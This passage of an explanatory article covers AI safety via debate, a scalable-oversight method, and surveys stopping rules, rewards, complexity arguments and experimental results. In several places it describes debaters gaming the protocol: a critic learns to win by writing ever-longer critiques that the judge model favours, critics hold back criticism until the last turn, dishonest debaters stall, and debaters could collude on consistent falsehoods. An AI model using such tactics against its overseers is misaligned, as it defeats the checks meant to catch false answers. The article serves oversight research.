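# When an AI Debate Should End and What the Debaters Should Aim For

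## How AI debate works and the two choices it leaves open

In AI safety, debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about the answer to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and gives a verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system.

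Developers need such methods because much of AI training depends on human approval. A person rates a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. If the rater cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound right, whether or not it is right. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares this to hiring a physicist and setting the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist little reason to do careful work.

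*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains how people end up in the layperson's position. Bias distorts their quick judgments. Some questions require knowledge they lack. For example, whether an injury counts as malpractice may depend on both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more reasoning than a person can manage. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gave the example of asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease. The model might combine the evidence better than any chemist, but its suggestions are of little use if nobody knows whether to trust them.

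In a debate, a second AI system looks for errors, so the judge only has to follow the dispute. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a strong program's move is the best one, but if two strong programs play on from that move to the end, the beginner can count the score.

### The 2018 game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and follows an instruction for picking the winner, such as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

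The case for the game rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an opponent can easily refute a false statement, and training should lead to an honest equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by switching from honest to dishonest play. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting. They also prove a theorem relating the number of turns in a debate to how hard a question it can settle, but the theorem concerns idealised debaters and judges, and they offer it as an analogy.

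The debate game was designed for training. Copies of one model argue both sides of many questions and learn from the verdicts. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

In their example, two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on vacation, and the traveller is the judge. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and now Alaska looks like the answer. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. In Irving and Askell's version, Alice can think of nothing more to say, and Bali wins.

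Over three turns, the judge has leaned toward Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. For this reason, Irving and colleagues end the debate when a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels able to decide.

The debate also leaves out many considerations, such as the beaches and the price of flights. This is meant to be acceptable because a skilled Alice would have picked the most damaging objection to Bali, so if that one fails, the rest would probably have failed too. Alice also can't switch to another destination. If Alice had answered Bali with Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. All of this depends on the debaters' skill. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan that one transcript is evidence for the winning answer only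 if the loser was raising the relevant criticisms. If an unskilled Alice never thinks of passports, the judge learns nothing about Bali from Alice's loss.

### Versions of debate

Experimenters have changed nearly every part of this design, and a finding about one version may not carry over to another.

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose what to argue, and Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage that the rules force nobody to lie. Many later experiments assign the sides, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. When a listener questioned this, Bowman compared it to a criminal trial. A developer cannot assume that a model will choose the side its evidence best supports, and an adversarial procedure suits a setting where everyone's motives are suspect. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models),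 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in open debate, where one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it.

The vacation debate sets two rival answers against each other. In the other common form, a proposer offers one answer, a critic assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) poll the judge model eight times and reward the critic only for votes that reject the answer. If six votes accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

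Debaters may take turns, or both may write at once, seeing only earlier rounds (a round is one turn from each). Alternating turns give one debater the advantage of the last word. Simultaneous turns remove that advantage, though Irving and colleagues thought the game might be noisier and harder to learn.

Experiments also differ in what makes the judge weaker than the debaters. Many create an information gap by letting the debaters see evidence that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each turn could include up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story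 with AI debaters. An information gap is a convenient but imperfect substitute for superior ability, because a debate can then help the judge merely by supplying missing facts. Without a gap, the judge sees the whole problem but is worse at solving it, which is closer to the situation debate is supposed to address.

Finally, an experimenter can use debate only to help a judge, or can also train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. The first use tests whether a transcript leads the judge to the right answer. Only training shows how debaters change when they are rewarded for winning.

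| Design | Sides | Answers under debate | Turns | Information gap | Trains debaters on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 game | Chosen | Two | Alternating | Optional | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Assigned | Two | Simultaneous openings, then alternating | Yes | No |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Assigned | Two | Simultaneous | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Assigned; one side chosen in open debate | Two | Both kinds | On some tasks | No |
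| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Chosen | One, with a critic | Simultaneous | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Critic paid to oppose | One, with a critic | Alternating | No | Yes |

### Consultancy and direct answering

To test whether debate helps, Michael and colleagues introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which one consultant argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They also allowed it twice as much text per turn, so that the judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of having an opponent. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which the expert sometimes tries to mislead.

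That design makes consultancy easy to beat. An adviser who must defend a falsehood half the time, with nobody to object, will lower the judge's accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. Elasky and colleagues use this version, so any gain from debate in their experiments comes from adding a critic rather than from no longer forcing the adviser to lie. They also run debates that stop after the opening statements. Comparing these with full debates isolates the value of rebuttals, in which a debater answers the opponent's previous turn. If rebuttals add nothing, the debate could have ended after the opening statements.

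The simplest comparison is direct answering, where the judge answers with no debate or adviser. It shows whether debate or advice improves on what the judge could do alone. When the debaters have a story that the judge lacks, experimenters often run this comparison twice, using a judge without the story to set a floor and a judge with it to set a rough ceiling. Beating the floor is only a modest achievement, since the debaters quote from a text that the unaided judge never sees. Beating direct answering is much harder when the judge already has all the information, and results in that setting are mixed.

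### What ends the debate, and what a debater earns

The 2018 game has a turn limit and a reward for winning the verdict. A designer could change either and still have a debate. There are at least five kinds of stopping rule, the rule that fixes when the debate ends and a verdict is due:

- **A preset limit.** Khan and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance, normally at three. If the vacation debate stops after three statements, counting the opening answers, Alaska wins. After four, Bali does.
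- **The judge.** In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the judge decides after each round whether to stop or to pay a small penalty and hear more. A confident traveller would stop at the word Bali, before anyone had mentioned passports.
- **A debater.** Alice makes a concession, an admission of having no good reply, and that ends Alice's side of the argument.
- **A disputed step.** The debaters narrow their quarrel to one claim, here how long a passport takes, and the judge's view of that claim settles everything. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, each debater concedes or challenges the other's objections, and the next round deals with a single challenged objection. This repeats until no challenges remain or the debate reaches a maximum depth.
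- **Agreement.** Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let each side keep its answer or adopt the other's after every exchange. The discussion stops once both hold the same answer, or at a maximum number of turns if they never do.

The designer must also choose what the debaters should aim for. Debaters are usually rewarded according to the judge's verdict, which can be a win or loss or something more graded. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so moving the judge from 50% to 80% raised the score from −1 to about −0.32. The choice matters because a win-or-lose reward gives a losing debater reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The gamble might turn up a subtle and important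 argument, or it might be a lie.

A debater could instead be rewarded for getting its opponent to give up its own answer and agree. Or the goal could be accuracy. Rewarding accuracy requires someone who knows the right answer, and debate is for cases where no supervisor does. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because, without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by telling both models to look for the correct answer together, and they assume that the models generally comply.

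These two choices have to be made together, because a debater rewarded for winning will exploit whatever rule ends the debate. In the vacation example, with a limit of three statements, Alice wins with the passport objection even though Bob could have answered it in one sentence. Her objection doesn't have to be sound, because Bob has no turn left to reply. Adding a fourth statement would give Bob the same advantage, since he could invent the two-week service and Alice could not correct him. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes a training experiment in which critics exploited the last turn this way, holding back their most valuable criticism until the end.

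If the judge decides when to stop, Bob's best strategy is to praise the sunshine and hope for a verdict before passports come up. If the debate runs until someone concedes, Alice has no reason to concede, because she can still object to the jet lag and the price of the flight, and one of those objections might confuse the judge. Barnes and colleagues saw human debaters do something similar when arguing the dishonest side. One of them, asked an awkward question about the density of an iceberg, pretended not to understand it in order to stall. Michael and colleagues decided against discouraging this by penalizing debaters for length, because a debater who expected to lose would then have a reason to lose faster, perhaps by arguing worse.

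Narrowing the debate to one disputed step gives each side a motive to steer towards the step the judge is most likely to get wrong. Barnes and colleagues had not settled how to choose among the challenged objections, so they made the conservative assumption that the dishonest debater chooses. Ending the debate only when the debaters agree works no better if they are rewarded for winning the verdict, because adopting the opponent's answer means losing. Rewarding agreement itself would end the debate quickly, since Alice and Bob could both say Alaska in the first round and receive the reward.

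The length of a single turn can matter. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that in early training runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question, because the judge model favoured long text. This is called judge hacking, where a debater learns to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

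## Fixing the number of turns in advance

The simplest stopping rule is to end the debate after a number of turns that the designer picks in advance. Most debate experiments use this rule, partly because it is convenient.

A preset length gives both debaters the same chance to speak and makes results comparable. If judges do better after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but the debates ran twice as long, the extra text might explain the whole gain. With fixed lengths, an experimenter can add one turn, keep everything else the same and measure the effect.

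Fixing the number of turns also keeps the training game simple. If someone could end the debate early, the debaters would have to learn how to influence that decision while they were still learning to argue. Irving and colleagues worry that training could cycle between strategies even under fixed rules. Both debaters might become honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. A variable end point would add another source of instability.

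The main safety advantage of fixing the number of turns is that a debater can't choose when the verdict comes by influencing the judge. Even if Bob impresses the judge by praising the sunshine, Alice still gets a turn to bring up passports.

None of this settles what the number should be.

### How many turns a question needs

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to study how the number of turns affects which questions a judge can settle. They replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

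With no debate, H reads the question q and answers yes or no. The problems H can decide this way make up the class P.

If Alice gets one turn, she offers a statement x, and H checks it. The answer is yes if there is some x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). The problems that can be decided this way make up the class NP. Their solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a very large Sudoku grid.

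With two turns, Bob replies with a statement y, chosen to make H reject. Alice wins only if there is some x that H accepts for every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). One such question is whether there is a plan that no single objection can defeat. These questions belong to the class Σ₂P, one level above NP. A third turn lets Alice answer the objection and adds another "there is" to the formula, and a fourth adds another "for every". Each added turn moves the question up one level in the polynomial hierarchy.

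If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play and counting the primes below some enormous number. The proof is short because a standard theorem shows that any PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" claims, with an easy check at the end. Playing the debate perfectly amounts to working out whether the chain is true.

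So the theory supports a preset limit that rises with the size of the question. If every debate is limited to three turns, debate can only settle questions up to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Nobody has proved that the levels differ, though most complexity theorists believe they do. The argument also assumes that both sides play perfectly.

An addition problem illustrates the role of the extra turns. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the total of a list of 1,024 numbers. The true total is 50,000, but Alice says it is 50,100.

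Alice must now state a total for each half of the list, say 25,100 and 25,000. The judge checks that these add up to 50,100. Bob says the first half is wrong, so the dispute now covers 512 numbers instead of 1,024. Alice splits those in two, Bob again points to a half, and so on. Since Alice's total is false, at least one of her subtotals must be false at every stage, however she divides the error between the halves.

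After six exchanges the dispute covers 16 numbers. After nine it covers two, perhaps 47 and 52, and Alice has to defend the claim that they add up to 199. The judge adds them, gets 99, and Alice loses. A tenth exchange would reduce the dispute to a single number, which the judge could look up in the list. If Alice had been truthful, Bob would have had to attack a correct subtotal every time, and the last pair would have added up to what Alice claimed. Either way, the judge settles a dispute about the sum of 1,024 numbers with ten small additions.

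The debate has to lengthen as the list grows, but only slowly. A list of about a million numbers would need only ten more exchanges. Irving and colleagues point out that even a question about the average of a large data set needs a debate whose length grows at least logarithmically with the size of the data.

If the limit is six exchanges, the judge is left with Alice's claim about the sum of 16 numbers and Bob's denial. The judge has done six additions, and all of them came out right because Alice chose the subtotals to fit. Two-thirds of the debate has therefore produced no evidence about the total. But a judge who could add 16 numbers unaided could settle the dispute at that point. The number of turns needed depends on the judge as well as the question, because the debate has to reduce the disputed answer to something that judge can check.

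The example is also easy for Bob, because he can add and so always knows which half is wrong. More turns don't help in this way in an obfuscated argument, where neither debater can find the flawed step.

### Claims that nobody had time to test

Any preset limit will leave some claims untested. If the judge follows the obvious policy of ruling for whichever side seems more likely to be right, Alice has no reason to offer subtotals in the addition debate. Bob might show that a subtotal is wrong, and she avoids that risk by only asserting her answer. If judges have also noticed that the debater who answers first is usually right, because that debater gets first pick of the answers, Alice can rely on that record and call Bob a liar.

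A judge could instead accept every claim that goes unanswered, as judges of competitive debates often do. Debaters would then have a reason to answer each other, but whoever spoke last could say anything. Under another rule, the first debater caught in a falsehood would lose. This would punish lies, but debaters would again be safest claiming as little as possible.

A more promising policy is to weigh an unchallenged claim by how many turns were left to challenge it. Suppose Alice states a subtotal with eight exchanges to go, and Bob doesn't challenge it even though he would gain from exposing an error. The judge can take that as a sign that the subtotal would have survived a challenge. The judge should believe a claim made in the final turn only as far as it is plausible by itself. The judge also has to rule against a debater who refuses to justify a disputed claim when the opponent does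 justify theirs. Otherwise, neither debater will bother to break the sum down.

This policy works only if the debaters are already good. Early in training, Bob may stay silent because he didn't notice the error. Even late in training, his silence means only that he didn't expect to win the challenge in the time available.

Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that the limit is too short. In their example, the debate is about who wins a long board game, and Alice says that the 100 moves allowed won't settle it. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that the question could be settled. If he doesn't, Alice's plea of ignorance was justified and the judge rewards it. However, pleading ignorance could become the best answer to every question. A developer would notice if that happened all the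 time, but might miss the occasional case where Alice should have known the answer and Bob couldn't prove it.

A designer could also hide when the debate will end. Debaters who know the limit know exactly when a false claim becomes safe to make. If the debate instead had a fixed chance of ending after each exchange, every claim would face the same risk of a challenge. But in the addition debate, with a one-in-ten chance of ending after each exchange, only about 43% of debates would reach the ninth exchange, the first in which the judge can check anything.

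### The last word

Irving and colleagues measured how much going last helps a debater in a game with handwritten digits. Both debaters could see the image, but the judge, an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few pixels, could not. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six.

The honest debater won 90.4% of the games when it moved second, and so had the last turn, and 87.4% when it moved first. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge made any wrong guess. The honest debater then won 81.5% of the games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Moving second therefore raised its win rate by 3 points when the liar was committed to one answer and by 14 points when the liar could adapt its story. Making both sides state their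 answers at the start, as many protocols do, may remove much of this advantage. The last turn is probably worth more in ordinary language, though, because a debater can end on a false sentence but not on a false pixel.

Simultaneous turns give both sides the last word. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, uses this format. In a debate of two such turns, both sides write their openings without seeing the other's, and then each answers the other's opening. Neither side can answer the other's second statement, so two statements go unanswered, compared with one under alternating turns. This is fair to the debaters, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe the unanswered statements. The order in which the judge reads the statements can also matter. In the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*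 (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, both sides write at once but the judge always reads the critic second.

Irving and colleagues mention two other remedies. The debaters could argue the question twice, swapping the speaking order the second time, which doubles what the judge must read. Or the judge could give the disadvantaged side a head start, as in Go, where the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points. A head start requires judges to score debates in points, and it is unclear how to get such scores from people.

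### What extra turns add in practice

The early experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw passages the writers had picked out, and some saw both the passages and the arguments. The passages helped, but adding the arguments did not help further, possibly because the writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns to be useful.

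Later that year, Parrish and colleagues tried it in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid writers to argue against the existing arguments, and judges gave one verdict before reading these counter-arguments and another afterwards. Judges now had up to five minutes per judgment. When they had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after. Judges who saw passages without any arguments were right 74.8% of the time both times they answered.

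When the experimenters pushed judges harder to abstain if unsure, the second verdict was right about 4 points more often. But accuracy also rose by more than 3 points for judges who saw no arguments, so the counter-arguments can't explain much of the gain. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant once abstentions were set aside. The study does show that adding a turn doesn't automatically help, but it is weak evidence against longer debates in general because it had only one exchange of counter-arguments, written by freelancers, and judges could also search the story themselves.

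Elasky and colleagues tested the value of rebuttals with AI debaters in May 2026. The judge saw the whole problem, either a competitive programming task or a puzzle about transforming coloured grids, and decided whether the proposer's answer was correct. The proposer gave its answer, the critic gave an opening speech, and then both gave simultaneous speeches for two rounds. The researchers compared this format with open consultancy, which has no critic.

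They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines precision (how often the judge is right when giving that verdict) with recall (what share of the answers that deserve the verdict receive it). Macro-F1 penalises a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of the answers are right, that judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

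Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 15.7 points when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, and 14 points when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged. It was also 14 points when Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B debated and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged, but fell to about 7 with a simpler judge prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers that they accepted under consultancy. The other two pairings, a weaker Qwen pair and a pair of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, showed no effect.

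In every pairing, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone can't explain the difference between the two groups. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, since otherwise it has nothing to contribute, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the reviewed transcripts where the judge ruled correctly, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases under consultancy but in only 16–31% when a critic was present. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 91% of cases with a critic.

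Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case of each kind. In the first, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected the request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic gave it the specific input of three nodes and a sum of three, the judge worked out that the smallest possible sum was five and rejected the program. In the second case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly recorded in its table of checks that the code treated zero as a special case, and dismissed the objection.

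Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics. These are the macro-F1 scores for all eight combinations:

| Task | Debater / judge | Full debate | Debate without rebuttals | Full consultancy | Answer only |
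|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
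| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Rebuttals change the judge's score by less than two points in every row except the last, where they lower it by five. In mathematics, extra speeches by a lone consultant lower the score substantially because they persuade the judge to agree. This makes debate look better than it is when the two are compared. The gpt-oss judge scores higher after a debate than after consultancy, but no higher than when it sees only the answer. On the logic tasks, and for the stronger Qwen pair on code, debate beats showing only the answer by 15 to 19 points, so the gain there does not depend on the comparison with consultancy.

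A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. Elasky and Nakasako replied that, for the stronger Qwen pair's code results, random guessing at the same approval rates would produce a gap of about one point, while the real gap was 14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on that pairing and by nearly 11 on each of the logic pairings.

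A harder problem for their account is that the judges may do little checking of their own. The stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues themselves suspect that the judges often accept the critic's view without checking it. If so, the benefit comes mainly from having a good critic. Rebuttals give the proposer a chance to correct a bad critic, but they made little difference in these debates.

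Rebuttals did better in another experiment from 2026. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues, imitates training without changing any model's weights. For each question, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge model scored the results. To show what training on the judge's verdicts would favour, the experiment picked the solution that the judge scored highest from a growing number of samples, then checked whether it was correct.

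On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less correct. Adding a critique reversed this effect. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs in the Lean language. Giving the proposer the same amount of extra text for reasoning worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs. Arcadia Alignment tried selecting the most damaging critiques and found no clear overall gain over ordinary ones.

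The main results rest on only 28 questions, and the judge answered with a single word, without reasoning first. Still, a plausible explanation for the contrast with Elasky and colleagues is that their critic could agree with a correct answer, whereas Arcadia's prompts forbade the critic to concede. Arcadia's critic therefore attacked correct answers too, which gave the proposer false accusations to correct in its rebuttal.

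### How the theory and the experiments fit together

The complexity argument concerns which questions a debate of a given length can settle. It doesn't imply that more turns help when a short debate is enough, as it is for many programming tasks. A program is wrong if some input breaks it, so the proposer offers the program, the critic names an input, and the judge traces what the program does with it. In the hierarchy's terms, this is a two-turn debate, and a third turn is unnecessary if the judge can do the tracing.

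Further turns should matter when the judge can't check the critic's objection alone. The judge who imagined a special case for zero needed someone to ask which line of the code contained it. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that in training runs an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weakened judge but gave no advantage with the standard one. The results for the weaker pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues seem not to fit, since those judges also needed help and rebuttals didn't provide it. But the theory assumes that debaters use each turn to narrow the dispute, as Alice and Bob do with the list of numbers, and the debaters in Elasky and colleagues' study hadn't been trained to do that. If Alice and Bob merely repeated their totals for nine exchanges, the judge would be no closer to an answer.

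Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to judging finished answers, and leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training. Debaters trained on verdicts might learn to use later turns better. They might also learn to invent objections, and the proposer would then need a turn to reply.

To test whether a limit is long enough, Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last statements still change that opinion from one side to the other, the debate isn't working. By that test, one critique was enough for the stronger pairings on code and logic, where the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. But a steady opinion doesn't guarantee that the limit is long enough. In the addition debate, a judge who trusts Alice would hold the same wrong view after each of the first six exchanges.

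## Letting the judge stop when another turn is not worth its cost

A preset limit gives easy and hard questions the same number of turns. The designer could instead let the judge end each debate once the expected gain in accuracy from another turn falls below that turn's cost. The cost might be the judge's time, the price of running the models, or a single penalty that represents both.

Under this rule, debaters also never know which turn is the last, so they have to argue as if the opponent could always reply. Michael and colleagues suggest this is one reason their debates helped judges when the one- and two-turn debates run by Parrish and colleagues had not. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates could also question the debaters, and couldn't skim the story themselves.

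### Judges who paid for each extra round

The 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop a debate. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student.

The judge began by giving a probability for each answer, nearly always close to 50%. The debaters then wrote their opening statements, and in later rounds the judge spoke first, followed by each debater in turn. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including the verified quotations. The judge could ask questions or demand evidence. After each round the judge updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see.

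The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term is the same kind of logarithmic score that the debaters received: 0 for certainty in the right answer, −1 at 50% and −6.64 at 1%. Under this formula, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Without the penalty, they could have kept asking for quotations until they had seen the whole story. The researchers ranked judges by average score but paid them by the hour.

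One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer, partly because it had missed a mention of arms in the honest debater's evidence. A round later, the judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60% for the right answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge stopped at 99%. Stopping after the opening statements would have scored −1.74. The final score was about −0.11, including a 0.1 penalty for the two extra rounds.

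Across all the questions, people judged four kinds of session:

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

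With human debaters, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, against 5.8% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have reached about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. With GPT-4 arguing, they found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points.

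The table also suggests that judges were poor at deciding when to stop. Moving from 50% to certainty in the right answer gains one bit, and a round had to add 0.05 bits to offset its penalty. Human debate added nearly twice that per round on average. Human consultancy added only a fifth of it, yet judges continued for four rounds. Those judges would have scored better by answering 50% at the outset. However, these are averages over whole sessions, so they don't show how much the last round added.

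In human debates, stopping too soon was a common problem. Of the wrong verdicts, 25% came after a single round, and another 8% came when the judge switched to the other answer and stopped before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Only about 25 debates ended in a wrong verdict, so together these make up roughly eight debates. Michael and colleagues suspect that the 0.05 penalty didn't account for the effort of reading another round.

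Leaving the decision to the debaters hadn't worked well either. In a pilot where debates ran until both debaters agreed to stop, the debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their argument.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because later tests, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, use AI debaters and often AI judges, and some train the debaters or drop the hidden story. Most of these tests also fix the number of rounds, so they don't test the judge's decision to stop.

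### Working out whether to continue

Suppose a judge in the 2023 experiment is 80% sure of Alice's answer. By the scoring formula, stopping now has an expected score of

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = −0.72.

The judge thinks another round has a three-in-four chance of raising that confidence to 90% and a one-in-four chance of lowering it to 50%. These average out to 80%, as they must, since a judge who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. The expected score is −0.47 at 90% and −1 at 50%, so the average after another round is −0.60. The round would raise the expected score by 0.12, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for holding it, so the judge should continue.

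Say the judge reaches 90%, and another round has a three in four chance of raising this to 93% and a one in four chance of lowering it to 81%. The expected score would improve from −0.47 to −0.45. That gain of 0.02 is less than the penalty for another round, so the judge should stop. Michael and colleagues chose the 0.05 penalty using a similar calculation, in which another round is worthwhile for a judge at 90% if it raises confidence by even two points.

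Whether another turn is worthwhile depends on how the designer measures accuracy. In the first example, the extra round leaves the judge either at 90% for Alice or undecided, but never favouring Bob. If the judge earned one point for naming the right answer and nothing for confidence, the expected reward would be 0.8 with or without the extra round, so the round would not be worth holding. A turn makes the verdict more accurate only if it might reverse that verdict. The logarithmic score also rewards the judge for knowing how far to trust the verdict.

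A judge can also go wrong by looking only one exchange ahead. In the addition debate over 1,024 numbers, the judge can't check anything until the ninth exchange. A judge who considered only the next exchange would see no benefit and stop immediately. But nine exchanges cost 0.45 and take the judge from 50% to certainty, a gain of one point. The judge therefore has to compare stopping with the best plan for the rest of the debate. With a million numbers, the debate would take 19 exchanges and cost 0.95, so it would barely be worthwhile.

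### Wald's sequential test

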